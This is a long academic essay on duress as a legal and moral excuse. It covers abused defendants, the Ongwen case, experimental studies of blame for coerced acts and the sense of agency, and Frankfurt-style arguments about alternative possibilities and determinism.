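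Duress is also a poor fit for an abused wife because English law requires a threat of immediate or almost immediate harm. A controlling husband may not need to make one, because years of violence have taught his wife what will happen if she disobeys. If he tells her to collect a parcel of drugs, she may have no specific threat to describe in court. Section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives trafficked people in England and Wales a wider defence. It covers adults compelled to offend by slavery or exploitation, if a reasonable person in their situation would have had no realistic alternative. It does not require a threat of death or serious injury, but it excludes a long list of grave crimes, including murder.

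An abused woman who kills her abuser cannot plead duress, because he did not order her to kill him. The Law Commission explains that English law has no special defence for her. She may plead self-defence, or she may plead a loss of control or an abnormality of mental functioning, either of which would reduce murder to manslaughter. In 2006 the Commission wanted to drop the requirement that such a person must have lost control, because women more often react with a mixture of anger, fear, frustration and desperation. The government kept the requirement because it feared opening the defence to cold-blooded killers. Keeping it repeats the mistake of giving a panicking bank teller a better excuse than a calm one. A woman who has lived in terror for ten years may have just as much to fear when she is thinking clearly. The Commission is now reviewing these defences and the complaint that women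 who kill abusive men serve disproportionately long prison terms.

Dominic Ongwen's case at the International Criminal Court involved a more extreme history of control. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted Ongwen when he was about nine, and he grew up in it and rose to command a brigade. The court's statute allows a plea of duress even for killing. The defendant must have faced a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, and must have acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, without intending to cause greater harm than the harm threatened. In 2021 the trial judges rejected Ongwen's plea and convicted him of 61 crimes. They found that he had not faced such a threat when he committed them, since other members had escaped and Ongwen, by then a powerful commander, had not always obeyed Kony. The judges took his abduction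 into account when they sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and the appeal judges upheld his convictions in 2022.

Ongwen did not choose to join, so nobody could make Bingham's complaint against him. But the court had to ask what he faced as an adult, and a childhood of terror does not mean that he was under threat at every later moment. If his upbringing reduced his blame, it probably did so by damaging his ability to recognise or act on the reasons against his crimes. On Brink and Nelkin's account, that is a matter of his capacities rather than his circumstances. The judges did not accept that he had a mental illness that removed those capacities, so his childhood could count only in mitigation. That is a rather crude way to account for it, since a court could take the same five years off a sentence because it had a small doubt about his capacities or because it felt great sympathy for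 the boy.

In 2021 the legal scholars Galoob and Sheley proposed that someone who controls another person over a long period can take over that person's authority to decide. This would help the woman with the parcel, because she would not have to point to a threat on the day she collected it. Her husband has taken over decisions that were hers to make, perhaps including where she goes, whom she meets and what she spends. The proposal also improves on Bingham's picture of a surrendered will, because it distinguishes the driver in *Hasan*, who handed some of his authority to criminals when he went to work for them, from the wife, whose husband took hers by force.

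The proposal needs a limit. Suppose the husband tells her to smother a neighbour's baby. He may control her life as completely as he did when he sent her for the drugs, but most people would expect her to refuse. Kony's control over Ongwen as a child was surely greater than most husbands', but by the time Ongwen was ordering attacks on villages, he had authority over thousands of people. So someone else's control cannot excuse every act it produces. We still have to ask how bad the act was and what harm would have followed from refusing, including beatings over the following weeks. A fair-chance account can include that harm, but only if it is not restricted to a single threat at a single moment.

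## Experiments on how people judge coerced acts and how coercion feels

Judges and philosophers who write about duress often appeal to what most people would say about a threatened person, and sometimes to how it feels to act under someone else's control. These claims are partly psychological, and researchers have tested some of them. In most of the experiments, participants read a short story and rate the person in it. In a few, experimenters order participants in a laboratory to hurt each other.

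### A man who wanted to shoot

The soldier at Branjevo who shot prisoners gladly faced the same threat as Erdemović but seemed not to share his excuse. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether ordinary people draw this kind of distinction. In their story, Bill is flying home from a holiday during which he learned that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. In one version he has decided to kill Frank, and in the other to forgive them both. Eight hijackers then seize the plane, hand Bill a pistol with one bullet and point four machine guns at him. They will kill Frank, Bill and ten other passengers unless Bill shoots Frank. Bill shoots him, either "feeling no reluctance" or appalled at what he is doing.

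The researchers also varied how much choice Bill had. In a milder version, there are only three hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he might stall or fight back. In the most extreme version, added in a second experiment, the hijackers inject Bill with a "compliance drug", and he watches his own hand raise the pistol and fire. Participants had to assume that the drug worked perfectly. The first experiment had 72 participants and the second had 48, all from philosophy classes at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death.

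| Bill's situation | Bill wanted to kill Frank | Bill did not want to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hijackers, some chance of resisting | 5.49 | 4.38 | 1.11 |
| Eight hijackers, no chance of resisting | 4.81 | 3.11 | 1.70 |
| Compliance drug | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

The first two rows average the two experiments. For comparison, 48 Princeton students rated Bill's responsibility at 6.44 on average when he bought a gun, followed Frank through the streets and shot him without being forced to. Under the threat of the machine guns, the reluctant Bill's rating was 3.33 points lower than this. The rating of the willing Bill, who wanted Frank dead, was only 1.63 points lower, about half the reduction.

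"Responsible" can just mean that someone caused a death, but the same pattern appeared on a scale that combined whether Bill was to blame, whether he should feel guilty and whether he acted wrongly. Quality-of-will theories would predict this pattern, but it is harder for the lesser-evil account to explain. Frank will die whatever Bill does, and refusing would cost eleven more lives, so shooting is the lesser evil whether or not Bill hates him. A defender of that account could say that the willing Bill acted permissibly from a vile motive, but would then need something besides the balance of harms to explain why people blame him more.

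The drug result is the most surprising. A man whose hand moves by itself is in the same position as driver (d), whose hands are forced by a stronger person, and it is hard to see how hating Frank could make him responsible for the shot. Woolfolk and his co-authors suggest that some readers avoid the bottom of any scale, which may explain why even the reluctant Bill scored 2.25, but not why the willing Bill scored a point more. The story's wording may also have contributed. To describe Bill's state of mind, the researchers reused wording from the first experiment, in which he "placed the pistol at Frank's temple", and this sounds like something he did himself. Only about eight students read each version in the second experiment, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

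Another problem is that, in every version, the willing Bill had decided to murder Frank before the hijackers appeared. Readers who thought badly of him for that had no separate way to report it, and may have expressed it by rating him more responsible for the death.

Murray, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, tried to separate the effects of intention and character on blame. They told 151 people about a man who wronged his roommate, for instance by taking his ice cream, and said whether he had meant to. After rating how much he was to blame, people learned something about his character and could revise their answers on a scale from −3 to 3. Learning of a vice such as dishonesty raised blame by 1.76 on average, and learning of a virtue lowered it by 0.52. In a second study, with 159 people, a trait changed blame only when it was relevant to the wrong. Selfishness, but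 not poor hygiene, raised blame for a man who took things. Nobody in these stories acted under threat, so the results support character theories of duress only indirectly. They do make it more plausible that readers of the hijacking story blamed the willing Bill for what the shooting revealed about him.

In the hijacking experiments, people did not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide between Bill and the hijackers. In the first experiment, ratings of Bill's responsibility and the hijackers' were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11, and the hijackers' rating fell only when Bill both wanted Frank dead and had some chance of resisting. This agrees with Bagnoli's view that holding the coerced person responsible does not make the coercer's wrong less serious.

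Two later experiments used a story about military misconduct in which a lieutenant gives a private orders and puts varying pressure on him to obey. One tested civilian undergraduates and the other cadets at a military academy. Both groups held the private responsible when his conduct expressed his own attitude to the act, even when he was under strong coercion. The cadets' result is useful because they know more about military obedience than philosophy students do.

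### When people call an act "forced"

Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, adapted Aristotle's example of the ship in a storm. They gave 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, a story about a captain caught in a storm whose ship will flood unless he makes it lighter. Half read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and the other half read that he threw his wife overboard. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the captain "was forced" to do this averaged 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

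In a second study, with 56 people, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require doctors to obey. The doctor knows in one version that the drug will cure a patient the doctor dislikes, and in the other that it will kill a patient the doctor likes. Agreement that the rules forced the doctor to prescribe it averaged 4.9 when the patient recovered and 2.9 when the patient died. In a third study, which worded the question differently, another 60 people agreed much more strongly that the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing when the drug would cure the patient (5.5) than when it would kill the patient (2.9).

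Phillips and Knobe think that people call an act forced when the alternatives seem unavailable, and that an alternative can seem unavailable because taking it would be wrong or foolish. A captain who throws cargo overboard to keep his ship from sinking seems to have had no choice, because hardly anyone would let a ship sink to save some cargo. If he throws his wife overboard instead, he still seems to have had the option of keeping her on board, because that seems the right thing to do. *Unifying morality’s influence on non-moral judgments* extends this kind of explanation to other judgements, such as whether someone caused an outcome or merely allowed it, and links them all to the alternatives people consider relevant.

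This is a difficulty for anyone who says that the parent in (b) is not to blame *because* the gunman forced them to take the car. If people decide whether the parent was forced partly by asking whether refusing would have been better, that explanation already depends partly on a moral judgment, though it seems to rest on a plain fact about the situation. Berger made the same complaint about Canadian judges who ask whether a defendant had a "realistic" choice. Wertheimer's moralised account of coercion fits the results better, since on that account whether someone has a reasonable choice depends on what the coercer demands.

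The explanation need not be circular, because Phillips and Knobe propose that people judge the option a person rejected before they judge the person. Someone could think that refusing to take the car would have been a terrible mistake, conclude that the parent was forced to take it, and therefore not blame the parent. But this explanation covers only people who did nothing wrong. Frowe's hostage, who kills an innocent person to stay alive, acts wrongly and so needs an excuse. If people stop saying "forced" once they think an act is wrong, then judging that someone was forced cannot explain why they might excuse the hostage. In ordinary speech, "I was forced to" may be closer to a justification than to an excuse.

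The cases of the doctor and the captain alone are not enough to support this conclusion. The doctor faced nothing worse than breaking hospital rules. Throwing a wife into the sea is so outrageous that people may have rejected any statement that seemed to defend the captain. They might judge a hostage with a gun to his head more sympathetically.

Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, added a sailor to the ship story. The captain orders him to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. The researchers asked some people whether the captain forced the sailor to do it, and others whether the sailor was forced. When the sailor threw cargo, the two questions got similar answers. When he threw passengers, people were more willing to say that the captain forced him than that he was forced, even though the first implies the second.

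The same thing happened in a story based on real war crimes, in which a commander orders soldiers to torture captured rebels. Average agreement was 5.54 with the statement that the commander forced the soldiers and 4.53 with the statement that the soldiers were forced. In the last of their main experiments, Young and Phillips asked everyone whether the captain forced the sailor, but told the story from either the captain's side or the sailor's. Agreement averaged 5.11 when the story followed the captain and 3.96 when it followed the sailor, although the men's actions were the same in both versions.

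Young and Phillips suggest that people want to blame whoever they are thinking about, and adjust their judgment of whether anyone was forced to fit. They compare this with a trial, where jurors might assess duress differently depending on who is being tried. A jury trying Murray alone might readily agree that he forced Howe and Bannister to kill, while a jury trying Bannister alone might doubt that Murray forced him.

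The inconsistency is milder than the word "paradox" implies. In a pilot study, 83 people answered both questions about the passengers. Their average ratings were 4.84 for whether the captain forced the sailor and 4.16 for whether the sailor was forced, both above the midpoint of the scale. Just over half gave the same answer to both questions, 29 showed the predicted gap and 11 the opposite. Many people apparently correct themselves once they see the two questions together, which suggests that the inconsistency comes more from inattention than from a rule they would defend.

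A slip of this kind still matters if a theory relies on the word "forced". It matters less for a theory based on what the sailor would have lost by refusing and how many passengers he drowned, because those facts are the same whichever man the story follows. People might weigh those facts inconsistently too.

### How it feels to act on orders

People who have done wrong under pressure sometimes say that it did not feel like their own act, but they have a motive to say so. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for a measure that would be harder to fake. When someone presses a key and a tone follows a moment later, they usually judge the gap to be shorter if they moved deliberately than if someone else pushed their finger down. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding, and many treat a longer estimate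 as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

Sixty female students took part in the first experiment in pairs, and the analysis included 58 of them. One student in each pair pressed the keys while the other sat opposite as the "victim", and later they swapped. In one group, a key took five pence from the victim and gave it to the student who pressed it. In another group, the key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the presser five pence. A different key did no harm and earned nothing. When the student was free to choose a key, the experimenter looked away. When she was under orders, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press each time. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each key press, and she wrote down how long she thought the gap had been.

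The estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when the students chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. In a second experiment, which used only shocks and kept 20 of its 22 participants, the averages were 366 and 424.5. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the tone, which was weaker under orders. Asked directly how responsible they had felt, the students gave average answers of 87 per cent for free choice and 35 per cent for orders.

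The time estimates under orders were about as long as when the experimenter pushed the student's finger down. Caspar and her co-authors found no sign that the effect of orders depended on harm. It also appeared when the experimenter ordered the student *not* to give a shock, so it cannot be a special excuse for people whom others make do wrong. This limits the support that the time estimates give to the oldest explanation of duress, on which the parent in (b) resembles the driver whose hands somebody else moves. The brain response fits that explanation even less well, because it was weaker under orders than when the experimenter moved the finger. If this response measured control, students who pressed a key themselves would have had less control than students whose fingers somebody else pushed.

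The experimenter also gave the students orders without threatening them, so they did not risk losing anything like a child or an arm by refusing. For much the same reason, Brink denied that Milgram's volunteers acted under duress. A real threat might weaken the sense of agency further or sharpen it. Ruzic, for example, may have been painfully aware of everything she did as she walked through an airport with heroin strapped to her body. Another weakness of the design is that free choice always came before orders. The researchers did this to keep the orders from influencing the students' own choices, but boredom or practice could have lengthened the later estimates.

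Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would not measure responsibility. A commuter who has driven the same road for twenty years may hardly feel that he is doing anything as he runs a red light, but he is still to blame. In 2018 some of the same researchers reported in *Only giving orders?* that the sense of agency was lower both in people who took orders and in people who gave them. If a weaker sense of agency meant less responsibility, two people could reduce their combined responsibility for a shock just by having one order it and the other give it, and armies could reduce theirs in the same way.

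Later work has also made the measure harder to interpret. According to *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025), the effect shrinks as people learn a task, although people who perform better generally report a stronger sense of agency. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) notes that psychologists still disagree about whether binding directly reflects the experience of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* adds that researchers have rarely found reliable correlations between the time estimates and the brain's response to the tone.

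Some studies examine refusal rather than obedience. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) compares civilians with officer cadets. Participants' time estimates suggest that they felt less agency when they disobeyed an order than when they obeyed it, although the statistical evidence was weak. If the finding is right, someone who defies an order to hurt a stranger may feel less like the author of the act than someone who complies, though people would still admire the refusal just as much.

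Brain scans raise the same problem about differences between people. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, suggest that activity in the middle of the frontal lobes may help people keep a sense of accountability when they follow orders. Suppose two soldiers obey the same order for the same reasons, but only one still feels accountable. It would be perverse to blame him more because of that feeling.

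The feeling matters more when a court has to decide whether a defendant is lying. Haggard, who worked on the 2016 experiments, told Scientific American that the experiments do not legitimate the "Nuremberg defence" of only following orders, but that the claim might match what the person experienced at the time. He added that people who give orders should perhaps bear more responsibility. That may be good advice, but the reason is that commanders start these harms and could stop them, which does not depend on what the experiments found about how subordinates feel.

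### Verdicts as evidence

Philosophers often reject a theory because it gives the wrong answer about a case, for example by clearing the driver who took a bribe. Cushman and Greene (2011) call this common practice and suggest it may be continuous with the everyday habit of inventing principles to fit reactions we already have. If verdicts about cases are the evidence, it matters who shares them and what changes them.

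An experiment can show that fewer people share a verdict than a philosopher assumed. It can also show that a verdict depends on something nobody would defend as relevant, such as whether a story follows the captain or the sailor, which is a good reason to trust the verdict less. *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay* (Weigel 2009) defends such studies partly on the ground that they raise questions about relying on armchair intuitions, even where critics find fault with a particular study.

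But an experiment cannot show which influences are relevant. People use "forced" differently for the cargo and the wife, which could be a bias or a correct response to the fact that a wife matters more than cargo. The ratings would be the same either way, so choosing between these readings requires an argument about what we owe each other.

Popular agreement is also only limited evidence that an excuse is good. If a survey in Alberta in 1980 had found that most people sympathised with the taxi driver in *Fraser*, his plea of "homosexual panic" would have been no better. The samples in these experiments are narrow in any case, since most of the laboratory participants have been Western students. *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* is an exception. It studies Rwandans born after the genocide, some living in Rwanda and some abroad, because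 many people in Rwanda explain the killings by saying the killers followed bad leaders.

Ordinary people's judgements matter more directly in law, where jurors may have to decide what a person of reasonable firmness would have done. If jurors' view of the force depends on who is on trial, a judge could ask them to consider the threatener and the threatened person together before deciding, as participants in the pilot study did.

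The hijacking experiments also leave open whether ordinary people distinguish an excuse from a justification. Ratings of whether Bill acted wrongly and whether he was to blame rose and fell together, so the researchers could combine them into one scale. Perhaps most people do not separate the two questions, or perhaps the story gave them no reason to. Even if people never separate them, Kelly's reasons for doing so would still hold, since they do not depend on how most people talk.

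## Whether the excuse depends on being able to do otherwise

People who give in to a threat often say "I couldn't have done anything else." If that is literally why we excuse them, the same excuse may cover many other people. The principle of alternative possibilities holds that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise, and threats are a standard illustration of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We would normally blame Kurt, but not if a bully coerced him or somebody had brainwashed him. It is a short step from such cases to an argument about everybody:

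1. Duress excuses people because they could not have done otherwise.
2. If that is why duress excuses them, anyone else who could not have done otherwise has an equally good excuse.
3. If determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise than they do.
4. So if determinism is true, everybody has an excuse for everything.

If the argument is sound, a discovery in physics could show that the profiteer in (a) is excused as fully as the parent threatened by the gunman in (b). Compatibilists have to reject at least one of the three premises, while incompatibilists who believe in free will can accept them all and hope that determinism is false.

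### Four men called Jones

Harry Frankfurt, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), attacks the first premise. In his example, Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then orders him to do that same thing, threatening a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in, and Jones does it. Suppose Jones is the profiteer, and a gunman orders him to take the car he was about to steal. Frankfurt thinks Jones's responsibility depends on what part the threat played in his doing it.

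The stubborn Jones always does what he has decided to do, whatever the consequences. Jones ignores the gunman, and would have defied him if he had decided not to steal the car. He is as responsible as any other thief. But he is not a counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities, because the threat does not stop him from doing otherwise.

The terrified Jones forgets his plan to steal the car and takes it only out of fear. He may be fully responsible for deciding to steal it, but Frankfurt does not hold him responsible for the theft itself.

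The willing Jones takes the threat seriously and would have obeyed it, but he takes the car to sell it, as he had planned. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard to know this about anyone, and that a person might act on both motives. But if we did know it, we would judge the willing Jones as if nobody had threatened him.

Frankfurt concludes that a threat excuses a person only if the person acts because of it. He is unsure whether the gunman coerced the willing Jones, who is threatened but does not act because of the threat. He thinks his conclusion holds either way, because if Jones was not coerced, then coercion requires acting because of the threat, and if he was, then some coerced people are fully responsible. The soldier at Branjevo who shot prisoners gladly is in the same position as Jones.

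One objection is that the willing Jones could have done otherwise, by defying the gunman and accepting the penalty. Frankfurt mentions this objection without trying to decide how strong it is, but it creates a problem for the argument about determinism. If the willing Jones could have refused by accepting the penalty, so could the parent in (b), at the cost of the child's life. The parent is then excused for some reason other than being unable to do otherwise, and the first premise is false. If such a terrible penalty does remove the ability to refuse, the willing Jones could not have refused but is still to blame, so the second premise is false.

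### The man who never had to act

Frankfurt's fourth case is meant to rule out the objection that Jones could have refused. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He watches Jones closely and will intervene only if he sees Jones about to decide to do something else. He might then threaten Jones, hypnotise him or manipulate his brain directly, and readers can choose any method they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

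The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example. Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls and steers to the right. If she had started to go any other way, her instructor would have turned the car to the right himself. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still steered it.

Defenders of the principle have looked for something Jones could have done differently while Black was watching him. He could at least have failed to act *on his own*, in which case Black would have had to step in. John Martin Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and denies that they could make anyone responsible. In this one, Black would simply have controlled Jones, and it is hard to see why that possibility should affect whether we blame Jones for what he did by himself.

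David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more serious difficulty. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests a twitch of the face. If the sign guarantees the decision, something has settled what Jones will do before he decides, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible. If it does not, Jones can still decide otherwise after the sign appears.

In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), Mele and Robb constructed an example to avoid this difficulty. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same decision on his own then. Black therefore needs no sign of what Jones will decide. Critics doubt that blocking every other decision in someone's brain differs from determining which decision they make.

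Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the argument from duress does not depend on it. The gunman in (b) has already intervened, so the parent is not in the same position as the watched Jones. The willing Jones is a problem for the argument even without a device in his brain.

Frankfurt considers a weaker principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *because* they could not have done otherwise. He rejects it partly because we normally take this excuse to mean more than it literally says. Incompatibilists could also use it almost as easily as the original principle, since under determinism the causes that make an act unavoidable also produce it. He prefers to say that people are not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This excuses the terrified Jones but not someone who did what he really wanted to do, even if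 determinism is true. It applies less well to the calm teller, who gave up the code because she wanted to live and had concluded that giving it up was the best way to survive.

### People coerced into what they wanted to do

Courts may be more lenient toward the willing Jones than Frankfurt is. In *Coercion and Volition in Law and Philosophy* (2018), Pundik discusses defendants who were coerced into doing what they already wanted to do. One is Bednarek, a defendant in the Auschwitz trial that ended in 1965, who had taken part in killing and assaulting many people. Pundik doubts that there was evidence only of what Bednarek did of his own accord and none of what he did on orders. The court may have let the orders excuse him without asking whether he had been a willing killer.

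One could argue that duress never excuses people who would have committed the crime anyway. Pundik finds no support for this in the legislation or case law the paper examines, but the wording of some rules points towards it. The Model Penal Code requires that the person acted "because" of the coercion, and an Australian court in *R v Hurley & Murray* (1967) required that the threat had induced the accused to commit the crime.

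Pundik defends the more generous approach by revising the principle of alternative possibilities so that it concerns what people know about their alternatives. The watched Jones is responsible because he knows nothing about Black and thinks he is free to do something else. The willing Jones knows about the gunman, so he can plead duress. Someone who falls for a convincing bluff can also plead duress, although he could have refused safely.

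This explains the case of the watched Jones well, but it also excuses the willing soldier at Branjevo, who knew he would die if he refused. Judging by the hijacking experiments, most people would find that hard to accept. A court may still have a good practical reason to acquit the willing Jones, because it can rarely prove why a man with a gun to his head acted as he did. That would justify not punishing him, but it wouldn't show that he is blameless.

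The epistemic principle also does not support excusing everybody. Suppose the profiteer is a convinced determinist. He believes that only one course is open to him, but until he decides, he does not know whether it is stealing the car or going home. He therefore cannot say that he took the car believing that going home was impossible.

### What people mean by "no choice"

Most people who say they had no choice had other options, but bad ones. In an example from Chevarie-Cossette's *Excuses and Alternatives* (2021), a teacher in London is due to teach a class in Oxford when the trains are unexpectedly cancelled. A taxi would cost £200, so the teacher takes a bus and arrives 45 minutes late. The students should accept the excuse even though the teacher could have taken the taxi, whereas a surgeon on the way to an urgent operation should have paid for it.

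Chevarie-Cossette calls an alternative "eligible" if its moral or material drawbacks are not so serious that choosing it would be unreasonable. Suppose a bus driver loses control and can only hit a wall, which injures some passengers. If there is also a ravine beside the road, the driver has another option, but nobody would blame the driver more for not steering into it. So people seem to be excused because they lack an eligible alternative, even if they have other alternatives.

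Chevarie-Cossette argues that this ordinary excuse is our best reason for believing the principle of alternative possibilities, and that it does not support the principle after all. Suppose Jones steals Smith's wallet for the money. Unknown to him, somebody would have killed him instantly if he had hesitated. Nobody could reasonably expect Jones to die to save a wallet, so he had no eligible alternative, but he is clearly to blame. (The example involves a wallet because it might be fair to expect him to die if the alternative were murder.)

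The obvious repair is to excuse people who *know or reasonably believe* that they have no eligible alternative. This correctly leaves Jones without an excuse, since he had no idea that he was in danger. But the excuse then depends on what people believe, so it gives us no reason to think that responsibility requires actually being able to do otherwise.

The repaired version still excuses the willing soldier, who correctly believed that he would be killed if he refused. We need to add Frankfurt's condition that the person acts *because* of this belief. People under duress are then excused if they do wrong because they reasonably believe that every way of avoiding it would involve a greater sacrifice than we can fairly ask of them. The parent and the calm teller both meet this condition. The profiteer does not, and determinism would not change that, because it would not make leaving the car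 alone a greater sacrifice.

### What determinism would change

The third premise, that determinism would leave nobody able to do otherwise, rests on the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, Kurt's theft follows from the distant past together with the laws of nature. He has no power over either, so he could not have avoided the theft.

Compatibilists often reply that this is not the sense of "could" that matters for responsibility. Some say a person could have done otherwise if they would have done so had they wanted to. Others appeal to general abilities, such as skills, which determinism does not take away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness miles from any car. He can drive in the sense that he has the skill, although he can't drive anywhere at the moment.

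The table supposes that determinism is true and applies several senses of "could" to the two drivers.

| What "could" means | Could the parent have refused? | Could the profiteer have left the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Would have done so if they had wanted to | Yes | Yes |
| Had the general ability to do so | Yes | Yes |
| Had an acceptable alternative | No | Yes |
| Could have done so given the same past and laws of nature | No | No |

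The argument works only if "could not have done otherwise" has a single sense that is true of both drivers and in which the gunman is the reason the parent could not. In the last row, neither driver could have done otherwise, but the gunman does not make the difference, because if determinism is true, a driver who defied him could not have given in either. In the third row, the gunman is the reason, but only the parent lacks an alternative. The argument sounds convincing because the phrase changes its meaning between the first premise and the third.

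An incompatibilist can object to the "Yes" in the third row by saying that an alternative the past has made impossible is not an alternative at all, and so not an acceptable one. That may be true, but the parent has a different complaint, which is about how much would have been lost by refusing. The profiteer would have to complain that he could not have left the car, although he would have lost almost nothing by leaving it.

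### Wallace's reply

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, Wallace denies that excuses work by showing that a person lacked alternatives. In a review of the book, Fischer (1996) explains that for Wallace an excuse shows only that the person did not make a culpable choice, while an exemption shows that the person lacks the "powers of reflective self-control". These powers are the general capacities to grasp moral reasons and to control one's behaviour in light of them.

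Determinism would not give everyone either kind of plea. The profiteer chose to take a stranger's car for money, and that choice is just as culpable if its causes go back to the beginning of the universe. He also has the general capacities that a small child lacks, and Wallace does not require him to have had an opportunity to use them on that occasion.

Sliwa objected that Wallace turns duress into a justification. *Being Fully Excused* sides with Wallace and argues that nobody who does wrong is entirely without fault, even in cases such as duress that appear to be counterexamples. But Wallace's reply to the determinist holds even if Sliwa is right. Suppose the intimidated witness does wrong but is fully excused because resisting was too much to ask. Determinism still would not show that it was too much to ask the profiteer to leave a car alone.

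The teller whose mind goes blank is the best case for the opposing view, because an inability does excuse her. But she lost the ability to think, which most people keep most of the time. If determinism is true, it applies to both panicking and calm people, and the difference between them remains.

An incompatibilist can still say that it is unfair to blame someone for what the past made unavoidable. Widerker's defence of the principle relies on the blamed person being able to ask, "What would you have had me do?" If somebody coughs loudly through a lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth, the lecturer has no good answer. The car's owner can simply answer that the profiteer should have left the car alone. If determinism is true, the profiteer could reply that this was impossible. That may be a good reply, but it rests on a view about fairness and determinism, and cases of duress do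 not support it.

### Where compatibilists draw the line

If determinism does not excuse everyone, compatibilists have to explain which people are responsible. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are responsible when they identify with the motives that move them. A drug addict who is content to be addicted may be responsible for taking the drug even if he could not have resisted it. Frankfurt's 1973 account of coercion showed that this approach has difficulty excusing the parent, who endorses the love that makes them take the car.

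Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a different answer in 1998. They distinguish "regulative control", which requires alternatives, from "guidance control", which does not. A person has guidance control when the process that produces the act responds to reasons. Sally has guidance control of the car when she steers it to the right, although her instructor would not have let it go anywhere else. Her way of making decisions would lead her to turn left in some situations where she had good reason to, even if she could not have been in any of them that day. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for responsibility and is possible even if determinism is true.

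Both theories explain why the panicking teller differs from the profiteer. Her fear makes her recite the code whether or not she would endorse being moved by it, and she is no longer responding to reasons. But neither theory distinguishes the calm teller from the profiteer. The calm teller wants her wish to stay alive to move her, and she responds to reasons very well, if anything better than the profiteer, who ignores an excellent reason not to take the car.

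A compatibilist can say that these are theories of who is responsible for an act, and that not everyone who is responsible is to blame. The calm teller is responsible for giving up the code in that it makes sense to judge her for it, and one might even praise her good judgement. We excuse her because she had no acceptable alternative. This is a good answer, but it means her excuse does not come from the part of the theory about free will. Brink and Nelkin reflect this when they add situational control to the capacities a person needs.

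It also makes the original argument less tempting. If a threat can excuse someone who has full control over her actions, we can't treat every excuse as a sign that the person lacked free will.

### What incompatibilists can still say

None of this proves compatibilism. A car thief whom nobody threatened might have been sleepwalking, so the absence of duress does not show that he is to blame. Incompatibilists similarly hold that a person is to blame only if he was free of threats and also met some further condition that determinism would rule out.

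They can even accept what Frankfurt says about the watched Jones. Fischer argues in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that Frankfurt may have separated responsibility from control without showing that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Black makes Jones's act inevitable without helping to produce it, whereas if determinism is true, the distant past both makes every act inevitable and produces it.

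Peter van Inwagen's Direct Argument does not rely on the principle of alternative possibilities. Its premise is that if people are not responsible for something, they are also not responsible for its inevitable consequences. Nobody is responsible for the distant past or the laws of nature, and under determinism everything we do is an inevitable consequence of the two. Ordinary duress does not support this argument either. The parent is not responsible for the gunman's threat, but taking the car is not an inevitable consequence of it, since another parent might have refused.

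Manipulation is a more promising comparison. In his review of Wallace, Fischer imagines that somebody electronically stimulates a person's brain to implant a new value and a temporary reluctance to reflect on it. The person then does wrong because of the new value. Wallace had said that implanting a motive, like the influence of television or peer pressure, removes responsibility only if it disables the person's powers of self-control. Fischer replies that these powers may be intact, since the stimulation changes only their inputs. The person has made a culpable choice but still does not seem responsible. Fischer agrees with Wallace that responsibility does not require alternatives, but concludes that it depends partly on how the behaviour came about.

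Derk Pereboom developed a more ambitious argument of this kind in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later revised it. In every version of his example, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal advantage. Plum endorses his motives, as Frankfurt requires, and responds to reasons as Fischer and Ravizza require. He also has the general capacities that Wallace asks for. Only the cause of his self-interested reasoning changes:

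- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do, and this makes his reasoning selfish enough to lead him to kill.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill.
- His family and community trained him as a child to reason in the same way, with the same result.
- Nobody manipulated him, but determinism is true, and his reasoning and the killing follow from the past and the laws of nature.

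Pereboom expects us to say that Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists press the button. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last case either. If he is right, a person can meet all the leading compatibilist conditions and still not deserve blame.

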